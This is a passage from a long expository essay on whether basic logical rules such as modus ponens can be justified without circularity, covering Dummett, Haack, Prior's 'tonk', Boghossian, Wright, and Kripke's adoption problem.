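| 3 | "If A then B" is true. | line 1 |
| 4 | If "if A then B" is true, then if A is true, B is true. | the truth table |
| 5 | If A is true, B is true. | lines 3 and 4, **by modus ponens** |
| 6 | B is true. | lines 2 and 5, **by modus ponens** |
| 7 | So if A and "if A then B" are both true, B is true. | lines 1 to 6 |

The proof is rule-circular, because it uses modus ponens twice, but it is not premise-circular. Line 4 fails in Priest's logic LP, so anyone who accepts it has already assumed that a true statement is not also false.

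Proofs of less basic laws need not be circular. Michael Dummett, the British philosopher who began the modern defence of these proofs, gives an example in symbols that logicians often retell using a pub. Classical logic implies that every pub contains someone such that, if anyone there is drinking, that person is. This sounds false, but it can be proved. Either someone in the pub is drinking or nobody is. If someone is, that person fits the description. If nobody is, everyone there fits it, because a material conditional is true when its "if" part is false. This argument does not use the law, and it could convince someone who had doubted it. In *The Logical Basis of Metaphysics* (1991), however, Dummett grants that the charge of circularity is very plausible for simple rules such as modus ponens.

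### Dummett: explaining a rule to people who already use it

In a 1973 lecture, Dummett argued that a rule-circular proof can be worth having even though it is useless against a doubter, who will reject the step that uses the rule. Most philosophers who ask for a justification of modus ponens already accept it and want to know what makes it a good rule. Similarly, a doctor who explains a patient's fever is not trying to convince anyone that the patient has one, and she may be more certain of the fever than of anything in her explanation. Dummett calls an argument suasive if it is meant to persuade and explanatory if it is meant to explain a fact we already accept.

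Pinto (2001), in *The Justification of Deduction*, quotes Dummett's lecture on what needs explaining about deduction. For deduction to be legitimate, anyone who recognises the premises as true must already have done whatever the truth of the conclusion requires. For it to be useful, she must be able to do this without noticing that the conclusion is true. People in eighteenth-century Königsberg knew where their seven bridges were, but until Leonhard Euler proved it, they did not know that no walk could cross each bridge exactly once. A good account of deduction should explain how Euler could get new knowledge from facts that everyone there already knew.

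Dummett thinks premise-circular arguments are useless even as explanations, because success at a task we cannot fail shows nothing. A rule-circular proof is better only if it could have failed, and he admits that some could not. Suppose we explain "if" by saying "if A then B" is true when, if A is true, B is true. Then whatever rules we follow with our own "if" will turn out to hold for the "if" we are studying. Line 4 of the truth-table proof comes close to this. Dummett prefers richer theories of meaning, such as one devised for intuitionistic logic, which does not accept excluded middle as a general law. Even a logician who reasons classically cannot use that theory to show that excluded middle is valid, so we learn something when a proof within such a theory does succeed.

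According to *To Explain Deduction* (2017), the deepest part of Dummett's lecture explains deduction rather than justifying it. So Dummett mainly addresses the question of truth, one of the three that Ben might be asking, by saying why the rule preserves truth. He gives up on persuasion. Boghossian doubts that there is anything to explain. He does not see what it would be to explain why a basic law is true unless conventions made it true, and he thinks Quine refuted the view that they do.

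### Haack's modus morons

Susan Haack, another British philosopher, thought that proofs of this kind show too much. Haack (1976), in *The Justification of Deduction*, argued that deduction is as hard to justify as induction. Most philosophers see the problem with "induction has usually worked, so it usually works", and she thinks the truth-table proof has a similar one. To show this, she defends a bad rule in the same way. It is the rule of the man who sees a wet street and infers that it rained, which takes us from B and "if A then B" to A. Haack calls it modus morons. Varzi, in *Deviant Logic, Fuzzy Logic* (1998), a review of the book in which she reprinted the article, sets out her argument:

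1. Suppose that B and "if A then B" are true.
2. Then if B is true, "if A then B" is true.
3. By the truth table, if A is true, then if B is true, "if A then B" is true.
4. So A is true.

Line 3 has the form "if P then Q", line 2 is Q, and line 4 is P, so the last step is a case of modus morons, just as line 5 of the other proof is a case of modus ponens. We want to object that the last step is invalid, but a supporter of modus morons denies that, and the proofs were meant to settle whether the two rules are valid. Haack objects that if the proof of modus ponens counts as a justification, so does the proof of modus morons. She does not accuse the proof of modus ponens of begging the question.

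The two rules do have different consequences for people who adopt them. Paris is in France, so by the truth table "if 91 is prime, Paris is in France" is true. By modus morons, 91 is prime. Anyone who combines the rule with the truth table that Haack's proof quotes can derive every statement, whereas someone who combines modus ponens with the same table cannot. The rules differ in this way whether or not anyone notices. The difference will not persuade someone who is content to believe everything, but it gives the rest of us a reason to treat the two proofs differently.

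Some bad rules do less damage. The philosopher Marcus Giaquinto suggested the rule that from any statement we may infer that all snow is white. Boghossian reports a short proof that this rule preserves truth. Suppose P. Then, by the rule, all snow is white. So if P is true, all snow is white, and the rule therefore preserves truth. The rule adds only one falsehood, since some snow is dirty, and people who followed it could still reason sensibly about most things.

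Dogramaci makes a similar objection using statistical inference, a rule that we are right to use. Someone could argue that the rule is valid as follows. Take any individual m that is F, and suppose that 99.999% of Fs are G. By statistical inference, m is G. The choice of m was arbitrary, so the same holds for every such case, and statistical inference is valid. Yet statistical inference fails for Ringo Starr. Dogramaci finds nothing wrong until the last step, which generalises from an arbitrary case. He concludes that we may generalise from a rule-circular argument only if we already have justification for thinking that the rule has no exceptions, which makes the argument redundant. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that we learn that modus ponens is valid from the truth-table proof. It does not count against Dummett's more modest claim, since a person may explain something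 she already knows.

Haack replied to Dummett in 1982. In Varzi's summary, she argues that we need persuading even about what we already believe, since otherwise any belief that everyone shared would be justified. She adds that a logician who rejects classical logic could offer an explanatory argument for his own rules. The second point is stronger, because Dummett never says that agreement justifies a belief, but he does need some way to choose between two logicians who can each explain their own rules. He thinks they have to argue about which theory of meaning is correct, but that argument will also use logic.

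### Tonk

Perhaps modus ponens is better than Giaquinto's rule because it belongs to the meaning of a word. Someone who never inferred by modus ponens would not seem to mean "if" by "if", while nobody needs Giaquinto's rule to understand "all" or "snow". This suggests a quick way out of the circle, which is to say that the basic rules need no proof because they define the logical words. Arthur Prior, a logician from New Zealand, attacked this idea in 1960 by inventing a word, "tonk", and giving it two rules:

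- From A, infer "A tonk B".
- From "A tonk B", infer B.

If the match is off, then the match is off tonk Paris is in Peru, so Paris is in Peru. The two rules take us from any statement to any other. Yet people who used "tonk" could defend its first rule with a rule-circular proof, which Gullberg and Lindström give:

1. Suppose that A is true.
2. So A is true tonk "A tonk B" is true. (first rule)
3. So "A tonk B" is true. (second rule)
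4. So if A is true, "A tonk B" is true.

Prior's example shows that we cannot make a rule good by declaring that it defines a word. No truth table for "tonk" can satisfy both of its rules. When A is true and B is false, the first rule requires "A tonk B" to be true, and the second requires it not to be. The rules therefore do not give the word a meaning. Gullberg and Lindström add that no community could really reason with "tonk", because a practice of inferring everything from anything would not be deduction. If they are right, nobody could offer the proof.

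Dummett thinks that even consistent rules may fail to settle what a word means. Normally, if C follows from A and also follows from B, we may infer C from "A or B". In quantum logic this holds only if C follows from A and from B without help from any other assumption. Dummett imagines someone who follows the weaker rule warning that either deforestation will stop within ten years or human life will end before the next century is over. Even if you know his rule, you may not know what he has told you or how alarmed to be. Dummett therefore denies that logical laws justify themselves in the way the rules of a board game do. We use "or" in warnings and promises as well as in proofs, and its rules have to fit those uses.

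### Alston: relying on a source before checking it

All these proofs depend on a person's being allowed to use a rule before she has shown that it is sound. The American philosopher William Alston examined the same permission for perception in a paper of 1986. Suppose that Ana wants to know whether she can trust her eyesight, and keeps a record:

1. At noon I seemed to see a cup on the desk, and there was a cup on the desk.
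2. At one o'clock I seemed to see rain, and it was raining.
3. The same has happened hundreds of times.
4. So my eyesight is reliable.

Ana knows the second half of lines 1 and 2 only by looking. Her conclusion is not among her premises, but she would not be justified in believing the premises if her eyesight were not reliable. Alston calls this epistemic circularity, and argues that Ana can still become justified in believing her conclusion. If her eyesight is reliable, seeing a cup on the desk justifies her in believing that it is there. She does not first have to show that her eyesight is reliable, or even think about it. Her premises are then justified, and they support the conclusion.

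Alston's argument justifies trusting a source only if the source is in fact reliable. A fortune-teller could keep the same kind of record for her crystal ball, consulting it a second time to check each prediction, and we could tell her only that her argument works if crystal balls are reliable. Alston saw this, and he later argued that it is reasonable in practice to keep using our established ways of forming beliefs, because we have nothing better to replace them with. His account explains how Ana could be justified in trusting her eyesight, but whether she is justified depends on whether her eyesight is reliable, which she can check only by using her eyes.

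The account also seems to make justification too easy to get. In 2000 Jonathan Vogel described a driver, Roxanne, who believes her petrol gauge without ever having checked it. When it reads "full", she believes that the tank is full, and she infers from the two together that the gauge is right this time. After doing this every day for a month, she concludes that the gauge is reliable, though she has never looked in the tank. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. If Roxanne was justified in each of her daily beliefs, it is hard to say where she went wrong, but nobody thinks she has learned anything about her gauge.

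Dummett's remark about tasks that we cannot fail explains part of what is wrong with Roxanne's reasoning. Her gauge would have passed her test even if the needle had been stuck. Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that such cases pose a dilemma. If a source can justify beliefs before we have any reason to think it reliable, Roxanne's reasoning seems to be allowed. If it cannot, we need a reason to trust each source before we use it, which leads back to the trilemma.

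We call Roxanne careless but don't say this of logicians, because she could have used a dipstick and nobody has a comparable check for modus ponens. But we learn nothing from a test that could not have failed, even when it is the only one available. Defenders of rule-circular proofs still have to explain why those proofs are better than Roxanne's reasoning.

### Boghossian: blind but blameless reasoning

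In a 2001 essay, Boghossian proposed that a person may use a rule she hasn't checked if it gives one of her words its meaning, and that only such rules can support themselves by rule-circular proofs. This excludes Giaquinto's rule, because "all snow is white" has its meaning without it, and the rules for "tonk", because they fix no meaning.

He developed the idea in *Blind Reasoning* (2003), published with a reply by Timothy Williamson. Suppose you learn from a concert schedule that if today is the 20th, the pianist Martha Argerich is playing at Carnegie Hall. You see on a calendar that it is the 20th and conclude that she is playing there today. Boghossian asks what justifies this conclusion, given that your premises are justified.

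A valid inference is not enough for justification. Before Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem, someone could have inferred directly from "x, y, z and n are positive whole numbers and n is greater than 2" that xⁿ + yⁿ is not equal to zⁿ. The theorem guarantees that this inference never fails, but she would not have been justified in making it. Boghossian also uses Laurence BonJour's example of Norman, who is reliably clairvoyant but has no reason to think so. One day Norman finds himself believing, correctly, that the President is in New York. Most people think he is not justified, because it is irresponsible to accept a belief that comes from nowhere. This example also counts against Alston.

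However, requiring you to know that the inference is valid would be too much. Even if you somehow knew that every inference by modus ponens is valid, you would need modus ponens to apply this to the concert, just as Quine needed it to apply his decrees. So you would already have to be justified in using the rule.

Boghossian concludes that some reasoning must be "blind but blameless". It is blind because the reasoner needs no knowledge about her rule. Suppose that nobody can have the concept "if" unless she is disposed to infer by modus ponens. Then nobody could have checked the rule before using it, because she could not yet have had thoughts containing "if". So she is blameless for not having checked it.

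This seems to prove too much, since we can also invent words that nobody can use without making bad or unearned inferences. Boghossian discusses four, one of which is an old term of abuse for Germans:

| Word | When to apply it | What to infer from it | The problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| tonk | to "A tonk B", whenever A is true | B | It leads from anything to anything. |
| boche | to anyone who is German | that the person is cruel | The inference is false and insulting. |
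| aqua | to any water | that it is H₂O | Chemists had to discover this. |
| flurg | to any elliptical equation | that it can be correlated with a certain other kind of mathematical object | Mathematicians had to prove this, and finished only in 1999. |

The last two are the hardest for him, because he had earlier thought it enough to exclude rules that can lead from truths to falsehoods. The rules for "aqua" and "flurg" never do, yet it would still be absurd to learn chemistry by inventing a word. He now argues that "aqua" is a defective concept, because nobody can have it without believing that there is such a stuff. A careful inventor would make the word conditional, so that *if* some stuff composes water and is itself composed of H₂O, it is called "aqua". Physicists treat "neutrino" like this, so people who doubt that neutrinos exist can still use the word to say so. Boghossian holds that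 we should use the conditional version of a concept whenever there is one. The concept "if" has no such version, because the definition would have to begin with "if". He concludes that we cannot be at fault for using the ordinary concept and the inferences that come with it.

Boghossian's reply to "aqua" is ingenious, and it explains why only a few basic words can have this privilege. But it supports the claim that we are blameless more than the claim that we are justified. Someone who has unknowingly taken a drug may be unable to help thinking that people are following him. We would not blame him, but he has no good reason for the belief. Boghossian limits his paper to blamelessness and leaves open whether a justified inference must also be valid.

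Boghossian does not expect to persuade anyone. He points out that if we tell a sceptic who rejects modus ponens that he must mean something else by "if", and so does not really disagree with us, a clever sceptic will deny that the rule is part of the word's meaning, and any argument on this point would use modus ponens. Boghossian thinks this forces us to give up an attractive principle, which he finds in Thomas Nagel, that a genuine reason must be one that anybody could come to recognise. He concludes that some genuine reasons cannot move a person who doubts what they support, and he thinks our reasons for believing in other minds and the external world are probably of this sort.

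### Can someone understand "if" without modus ponens?

Boghossian's account fails if people can have the concept "if" without the disposition to infer by modus ponens. In his reply, Williamson pointed to someone who seems to do so. In 1985 the American logician Vann McGee published what he took to be a counterexample to the rule. Before the US presidential election of 1980, polls showed the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with another Republican, John Anderson, a distant third. People who believed the polls had reason to accept the first two of these statements but not the third:

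1. If a Republican wins, then if Reagan does not win, Anderson will.
2. A Republican will win.
3. So if Reagan does not win, Anderson will.

They would reject the third statement because, if Reagan lost, the winner would be Carter. Most logicians think McGee is wrong about the rule, perhaps because "if" means something slightly different in the first statement and the third. But that does not matter to Williamson, since nobody thinks McGee fails to understand the word "if". An expert can reject a rule for theoretical reasons and still be a competent speaker of English.

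A defender of Boghossian can reply that McGee objects to modus ponens only where one "if" occurs inside another, and otherwise uses it like everyone else. He may even be inclined to draw the inference about Anderson and resist it. This reply weakens Williamson's example but does not remove the worry behind it, because another theorist could doubt modus ponens even for simple conditionals, as supporters of LP do for the material conditional. We would still say that he understood "if" but had an unusual theory of it.

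The Italian philosopher Paolo Casalegno raised a related objection in 2004. Roughly, he suggests that people can show they understand a logical word without making inferences. We can imagine someone who looks at pictures and correctly judges whether sentences with "and" describe them, but who, because of a mental impairment, never infers "the cat is asleep" from "the cat is asleep and the dog is awake". It would be strange to say that he has no idea what "and" means. "If" is a harder case, because a picture does not usually show that a conditional is true.

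Without relying on examples of this kind, Schechter and Enoch object that meaning-based accounts do not explain why the rules they pick out are justified, even supposing they pick out the right ones. They compare modus ponens with inference to the best explanation, by which a detective concludes that the butler did it because this accounts for the evidence better than anything else. We are justified in reasoning like that, but would not be justified in regularly inferring the third worst explanation. Philosophers ought to be able to explain the difference, and why we may rely on memory and perception. Yet it is hard to name a concept that a person would lack if she did not infer to the best explanation. If something other than meaning justifies these methods, it may justify modus ponens as well, in which case the appeal to the concept "if" would not be the basic explanation.

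### Wright: trust that nobody has earned

Crispin Wright, a British philosopher who published a commentary on Boghossian's work, thinks some arguments cannot give anyone a first reason to believe their conclusions. Suppose you see a man kick a ball into a net while people cheer. You infer that he has scored a goal, and from this that a football match is going on. The second inference is valid, but it does not give you a reason to think there is a match, because what you saw is evidence of a goal only if you are already entitled to assume that you are watching a match and not, for example, the making of a film. Roxanne's reasoning about her gauge has the same fault.

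Wright's proposal, in papers of 2004, is that we have a warrant for some assumptions that we did nothing to earn. He calls it entitlement. Suppose that a project, such as finding out whether a story about Napoleon is true, depends on some assumption. Wright holds that we are entitled to the assumption if two conditions hold:

- We have no sufficient reason to think it is false.
- Anyone who tried to justify it would have to rely on further assumptions that were no more secure, and so on without end.

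The proposal owes something to Wittgenstein's hinges, though Wright, unlike Wittgenstein, says that there is a warrant for them. Wright extends the proposal to the basic rules of logic. We have no sufficient reason to think that modus ponens fails, and any attempt to justify it would use rules that are no more secure. We are therefore entitled to trust it, and he distinguishes this trust from belief based on evidence. A rule-circular proof can then start from this trust, and Dogramaci counts Wright as a slightly reserved defender of such proofs.

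Wright's conditions exclude modus morons and "tonk", since we have excellent reasons to think those rules lead from truths to falsehoods. Unlike Alston's account, they do not make an ordinary reasoner's entitlement depend on a fact about reliability that she cannot check. But they let in assumptions nobody should trust. A person who believes an undetectable spirit guides his dreams has no evidence against it, and any defence he gave would rest on assumptions about the same spirit. Wright can answer that we are entitled only to what worthwhile projects need, but then much depends on which projects are worthwhile. He also saw that the risk in an unearned assumption seems to spread to everything that rests on it, which he called the problem of leaching. If we only trust that modus ponens is valid, it is hard to see how we can be certain of the theorems we prove with it.

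Wright's account is only about justification. He does not claim that being entitled to an assumption makes it more likely to be true, and a sceptic who does not share the project has no reason to trust the assumption.

### Methods we cannot do without

David Enoch and Joshua Schechter put the weight on the project itself. They argue that we are justified in using a basic method when we cannot do without it in a project that reason requires of us, such as explaining what happens around us or deciding what to do. They spelled this out in a paper of 2008, on roughly these lines:

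1. Reason requires everyone to try to understand the world and to decide how to act.
2. A person could succeed in this by using a certain method.
3. She could not succeed if the method did not work.
4. So she is justified in using it, though she cannot show that it works.

The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach had defended induction in a similar way in 1938, arguing that if any method of prediction works, induction will. Unlike Boghossian's account, Enoch and Schechter's covers inference to the best explanation and perception as well as modus ponens. It also gives a reason to reject the rule of the third worst explanation, since nobody needs that rule to understand anything.

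Needing a method is not evidence that it works. A patient with a fatal disease and only one drug to try has good reason to take the drug, but this gives her no reason to believe that it will cure her. Schechter and Enoch distinguish the justification that knowledge requires from the kind a person would have if someone promised her money for believing something, so they have to show that needing a method is not like being paid to use it. They can say that the project is the search for truth, not for comfort or money. That makes the reason more respectable, but it does not show that the search will succeed. Stroud's objection to transcendental arguments applies here too, since our only possible method could fail.

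*On the Justification of Deduction and Induction* (2017) gives up the claim that the project is obligatory. It treats logic as a set of means to a thinker's aims, and argues that which logic someone ought to follow depends on her aims and limitations. Someone without such aims would not have to obey any logic, and the problem of justifying logic would not arise for her. This gives a clear answer to why we should use a rule, but it moves the circularity problem elsewhere, because we have to reason from aims to means to work out which logic serves our aims.

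### Reflecting with the mind one has

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, defended circular reflection more directly in a 2008 online essay, *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*. He asks why we should trust induction, or prefer simple theories to complicated ones. He answers that we should examine these habits as carefully as we can, using everything we believe, including the habits themselves, because nobody can judge their mind without using a mind. He wants to reason as well as possible from where he is. Like Boghossian, he offers an answer about justification but gives up on persuading everyone, including a listener who begins with no way of reasoning.

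Yudkowsky distinguishes this from saying "I am right because I am right". A person who reflects on her own thinking may find faults in it, such as remembering the horoscopes that came true and forgetting the others, and decide to write them all down. She uses a flawed memory to discover that her memory is flawed, and she ends up better off. Yudkowsky insists that every belief should be open to this kind of reflection, including beliefs about how to reflect.

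Yudkowsky also describes creatures who show that such reflection guarantees little. They think that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. When we ask why they keep to a rule that has always failed them, they reply that it has never worked before, so they expect it to work next time. Yudkowsky accepts that their rule supports itself as well as ours does. He thinks our starting point is better than theirs, but he has no argument that would convince them and does not think he needs one.

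The American philosopher Gilbert Harman similarly holds that people may keep the beliefs and methods they start with until a conflict among them gives a reason to change. Boghossian objects that recognizing a conflict already requires some logic, so a theory that starts from conflict cannot justify that logic. The objection also applies to Yudkowsky, since the woman with the horoscopes finds her mistake only because she thinks that a prediction cannot both come true and fail. Reflection, like Bartley's criticism, therefore cannot test the idea that a contradiction is a sign of error.

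Modus ponens is less protected than that, because people can reject it after careful reflection. McGee rejected some uses of it after thinking about an election, and Goodship recommended giving it up because of Curry's paradox. Most logicians considered the same cases and kept the rule, usually because they thought something else was at fault. They used modus ponens in their reasoning, but unlike Roxanne, they could have been convinced by the cases that the rule was wrong.

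## Kripke's adoption problem: can basic rules be chosen or given up? From 1974

Logicians who argue over whether to keep modus ponens seem to treat it as something we could give up, as physicists give up a theory. Quine thought we could give up any law of logic this way. Anti-exceptionalism is the view that we justify and revise logic in the same way as scientific theories. In the late 1960s the American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued on this basis that quantum mechanics gives us a reason to restrict the distributive law. This law takes us from "P, and either Q or R" to "either P and Q, or P and R". Roughly, a physicist could then say that a particle has a certain momentum and is in either the left or the right half of a box, without having to conclude that it either has that momentum and is in the left half or has that momentum and is in the right half.

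In 1974 Saul Kripke, an American philosopher and logician, argued that nobody can choose a logic in this way. He made the argument in a seminar at Princeton and a lecture at Pittsburgh but published neither. Romina Padró, who now publishes as Romina Birman, reconstructed the argument in her 2015 doctoral dissertation and named it the adoption problem. According to the blog post *On the adoption of logical principles* (2016), Kripke and Padró both spoke at a workshop at York on Kripke's then unpublished work. Kripke died in 2022, and an edited transcript of the Pittsburgh lecture appeared in the journal *Mind* as *The Question of Logic* (2024). He allows that we can invent and study formal systems with unusual rules, but he denies that we can choose logic itself, by which he means the structure of our reasoning.

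### A raven in a dark room

Kripke asks us to imagine a man, whom later writers call Harry, who does not see that a universal statement implies its instances. Harry believes that all ravens are black because Kripke has told him so, but when Kripke mentions a raven in a dark room, Harry cannot say what colour it is. Kripke then tells him that every universal statement implies each of its instances, and Harry believes this too. He agrees that "all ravens are black" is a universal statement and that "this raven is black" is one of its instances, but he is still not sure that the raven is black.

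To use what Kripke has told him, Harry would have to reason like this:

1. Every universal statement implies each of its instances.
2. "All ravens are black" is a universal statement.
3. So "all ravens are black" implies each of its instances.

Line 3 applies a claim about all universal statements to one of them, just as the conclusion about the raven applies a claim about all ravens to one of them. Harry never takes this step, which philosophers writing about the problem usually call universal instantiation, though strictly it also uses modus ponens.

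Fiore (2022), in *What the Adoption Problem Does Not Show*, works through the same difficulty for modus ponens. Suppose Harry accepts "if it is night, it is dark" and "it is night", but does not infer that it is dark. We tell him that if he accepts P and "if P then Q", he should accept Q. This advice is a conditional, so he needs modus ponens to follow it.

Fiore reports that Kripke saw a similar problem for non-contradiction. Someone who does not already treat P and not-P as excluding each other could accept the law and still accept both P and not-P. Similarly, Aristotle's opponent agrees that something is impossible and adds that it is also possible.

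In this debate, to adopt a rule is to start reasoning by it because one has accepted a statement of it. The statement has to guide the new practice. If a knock on the head caused Harry to start instantiating, he would not have adopted the rule. Birman puts the problem as a dilemma, in which people who already reason by a basic rule have no need to adopt it and everyone else is unable to.

Fairbank and Hlobil (2025), in *The Adoption Problem in the Philosophy of Logic*, present the problem as a set of claims that cannot all be true:

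- To adopt a rule is to begin reasoning by it because one has accepted a statement of it.
- To do this, a person must use the statement as a premise and infer what it implies about a particular case.
- For certain basic rules, that inference uses the rule itself.
- People can rationally adopt any rule of logic.

Kripke and Birman deny that people can adopt every rule. Several critics instead deny that a person must use the statement of a rule as a premise to adopt it.

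Kripke thought the argument refuted Quine. Quine had objected to Carnap that we need logic to derive anything from conventions, and Kripke could not see why the same objection did not apply to Quine's own web of belief. If we add universal instantiation to the web as a hypothesis, Kripke says, it "will not lead to a single prediction", so Harry can accept it and still draw no conclusion about the raven.

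### Two assumptions in the original argument

Boghossian and Wright agree with Kripke that some rules have a special status, but they think the original argument depends on two assumptions we can resist.

The first is that rules guide us by inference. A chess player who wants to castle may check that her king and rook have not moved, that the squares between them are empty and that the king is not in check or passing through it, and then infer that she may castle. If all rules guided us like this, and if inferring itself meant following a rule, she would have to make another inference before this one, and another before that, so no finite person could ever infer anything. People who think of inference as following rules must therefore accept that some rules guide us directly. Boghossian and Wright give the example of a tennis player who decides to come to the net on his first serve and stay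 back on his second. He can act on this plan throughout a match without repeatedly working out what it requires. If Harry could follow universal instantiation like this, he would not need to infer anything from a statement of it.

The other assumption is that Harry must have the habit before he hears the statement. The argument shows that applying the rule involves reasoning by it, but not that he must have reasoned by it earlier. Accepting the statement might give him both the ability to apply it and the ability to draw conclusions about ravens at the same time. It is hard to see how hearing a sentence could do this for someone who lacks the ability needed to use it, but Kripke's argument does not rule this out.

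Even if we grant both assumptions, the argument covers only modus ponens and universal instantiation. Someone who already had these two rules might still adopt new ones for "not".

### Harry's old "all"

Boghossian and Wright then describe a problem that needs neither assumption. Harry has to understand the word "every" in the statement we give him. He partly understands "all" and "every", and may look at a tray and correctly judge that all the biscuits on it are chocolate fingers. But his understanding does not include the step from "all" to a particular case. So when he hears that every universal statement implies its instances, he takes "every" in his own sense and gets no instruction about any particular universal statement. If hearing it somehow made him start to instantiate, it would have changed what he means by "all" without explaining the new rule to him.

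Perhaps Harry's understanding of "all" already included the rule, and he had never noticed. Someone who understands "downstream of" may realise for the first time that if Bonn is downstream of Mainz, and Cologne is downstream of Bonn, then Cologne is downstream of Mainz. Harry, like her, would have discovered something he was already committed to rather than chosen a new rule.

The problem arises for any logical word we must use to state its own rule. We could avoid "all" by telling Harry that he may infer "this is F" from "there is nothing that is not F", but then we would be relying on "there is" and "not" as basic words, and the problem would arise for them. Quine had noticed something similar about his decrees.

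This version is more convincing than Kripke's because it depends only on the fact that a listener interprets a sentence with the concepts he has. It does not show that Harry could never learn our "all" from examples, as children presumably do. Fairbank and Hlobil point out a problem with tying the meaning of logical words to rules in this way. If understanding such a word requires reasoning by certain rules, a logician who gives up one of those rules seems to mean something different by the word, and it is hard to see how she disagrees with her colleagues. Priest's critics faced the same difficulty over "not".

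Boghossian and Wright also use the problem against Quine's view that we are justified in accepting a law of logic only because it helps our theories predict experience. If Harry's understanding of "all" already includes instantiation, he has a reason to accept the rule whether or not any theory succeeds. Otherwise, he cannot collect evidence that the rule is useful, because he will never use it.

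A Quinean might answer that we can still ask which version of "all" or "if" works best in science, as physicists ask which geometry describes space. Boghossian and Wright reply that a geometry can describe an abstract structure without describing physical space, but that a valid rule cannot fail to apply to the world in this way. They add that we also use logic to reason about what would happen if the laws of physics failed, and success in the actual world is poor evidence that a logic is reliable for such reasoning.

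### Giving up modus ponens

None of this directly prevents anyone from abandoning a rule, since Harry does not need a new understanding of "if" to stop using modus ponens. Boghossian and Wright therefore give separate arguments about revision. They imagine that Harry, now reasoning normally, works on a scientific theory that keeps having problems. He gathers evidence for the claim "if I stop using modus ponens, I can expect to avoid these problems". To act on it, he has to apply it to his own situation, which requires modus ponens. So he cannot coherently justify what he does under his new policy.

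The tennis player example weakens this argument. If people can follow a conditional policy without inferring anything from it, Harry can follow this one and stop using modus ponens. He would have trouble only if someone asked him for his reasons. He might also use modus ponens one last time to conclude that he should give it up, much as Hume's sceptic uses reason against itself.

Harry might restrict the rule instead. Suppose McGee's election example leads him to use modus ponens except where one "if" occurs inside another. His new rule lets him infer Q from P and "if P then Q" provided that neither P nor Q contains an "if". This rule applies without exception to everything that meets its conditions. To apply it, Harry arguably still has to reason from a general rule to a particular case, and from the rule's conditions to what it permits. Boghossian and Wright conclude that he still uses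 unrestricted instantiation and modus ponens when he thinks *about* rules, and that he will do so however many restrictions he adds.

A restricted rule trivially holds without restriction in the cases it covers. For example, a rule that allowed modus ponens only on Tuesdays would hold on every Tuesday. The substantial claim is that applying any rule takes reasoning of these two kinds. Boghossian and Wright have already allowed that some rules guide people without inference, so they need to explain why the restricted rule could not do the same.

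Their best argument concerns how we could come to suspect a rule in the first place. Suppose that a chemist's theory yields a false prediction, and she wonders whether to blame modus ponens:

1. She can blame modus ponens only if she is right that the theory, together with her rules of inference, implies the prediction.
2. Working out what a theory implies takes reasoning, and hers uses modus ponens.
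3. If she stops trusting modus ponens, she no longer has a reason to think the theory implies the prediction.
4. So she no longer has a reason to think that there is a problem for which modus ponens could be to blame.

Boghossian and Wright compare the rule to "an unreliable witness to its own unreliability". Schechter objects that such a witness can be useful. Suppose Fred testifies that he is unreliable. If he is reliable, what he says is true, so he is unreliable. He is therefore unreliable either way, and we can conclude this without trusting him.

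They answer that if modus ponens is sound, the prediction does follow, but the fault may lie in the theory, the thermometer or another rule. So the chemist cannot say "if modus ponens is sound, then modus ponens is at fault", which she would need in order to argue as Schechter does. Miller could use a bad rule to refute itself because his premises about the number 7 were beyond doubt, which left only the rule to blame. Goodship's case for giving up modus ponens because of Curry's paradox does not conflict with Boghossian and Wright's claim that *experience* cannot discredit the rule, because they count revisions prompted by paradoxes as a priori.

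We can avoid the difficulty for most other rules. Logicians can replace a rule for "or", for example, with an axiom about "or" and derive its consequences by substitution and modus ponens. The chemist can then blame the axiom without having relied on it. But she cannot do this for modus ponens and instantiation, because she needs both to derive anything from an axiom.

Boghossian and Wright think these two rules are exceptional in how we know them, because our right to rely on them cannot come from their long success in science. We may adjust the rules, but we cannot coherently regard experience as having discredited them altogether. Boghossian and Wright think the same holds for some way of responding to inconsistency between a theory and the data, since without one we could not justify revising anything. They concede that their argument does not explain how we know that the rules are sound,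 if we do know it.

### Training instead of adoption

Devitt and Roberts answer Kripke by comparing reasoning with other skills. A high jumper who reads a description of the Fosbury Flop, in which the athlete goes over the bar backwards, cannot yet do it. She has to follow the instructions many times until the movements become automatic. Birman excludes training from her account of adoption because she wants Harry's acceptance of the principle to be his only reason for inferring as it says. Devitt and Roberts reply that without training nobody can learn any skill from a description, so it is no surprise that nobody can learn logic from one.

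Devitt at first thought that Harry could train himself, but Roberts persuaded him that this fails. If Harry tells himself to infer an instance from any universal statement he believes, he will draw endless pointless conclusions and miss the ones he needs. He needs an instruction such as "if I want to know about something, and I believe that it is F and that all Fs are G, then I should infer that it is G". To apply it to a particular case, he has to make inferences very close to modus ponens and universal instantiation, which are the rules he is trying to learn.

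So Harry hires an inference coach. Suppose he wants to know whether Alex, a lion in a film, can talk, and he believes that all the animals in the film talk. The coach tells him to infer that Alex talks. After many examples, Harry starts to make such inferences without help. His decision to hire the coach was rational, and he made it because he had accepted the principle, so Devitt and Roberts say he has adopted the rule. They think the same method would work for modus ponens.

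An abstract in the Saul Kripke Center's *Saul Kripke Memorial Conference* argues that Devitt and Roberts should accept that people do not acquire skills rationally, and that rational adoption is therefore impossible. Devitt and Roberts already agree that the training is largely not rational, but say the same is true of learning to jump. Whether to call the result "adoption" matters less than what the principle contributes. It gives Harry a motive to hire the coach, but the coach could have trained him just as well if he had never heard of it. The example therefore supports Kripke's claim that a statement cannot supply the practice. The example is also doubtful for modus ponens, because Harry seems to use that rule already when he reasons that if he hires a coach he will learn, and so he should hire one.

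Devitt and Roberts make two concessions to Kripke. They find it hard to imagine a creature that could understand the principle of universal instantiation without already reasoning by it, since our ancestors probably reasoned this way millions of years before anyone stated the principle. They also grant that beliefs about laws of logic differ from other beliefs. The belief that all ravens are black bears directly on what we should expect of a raven, but a belief about universal instantiation affects such expectations only if it changes how we infer.

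Devitt and Roberts still hold that any rule is open to challenge in principle, though they do not recommend giving up universal instantiation. They compare revising our rules to rebuilding Quine's boat at sea, where sailors stand on some planks while they replace others. They admit that this may not work for the most basic rules, and that anyone who uses a rule to reject it undermines her own decision. Following a suggestion from Daniel Boyd, they propose that her decision could stand if her new rules also supported it. That could work for someone who gives up excluded middle, because she can often make her case without it. Someone who gave up every form of modus ponens would need a case that did not use it, and it is hard to imagine one.

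### How much logic does a learner need?

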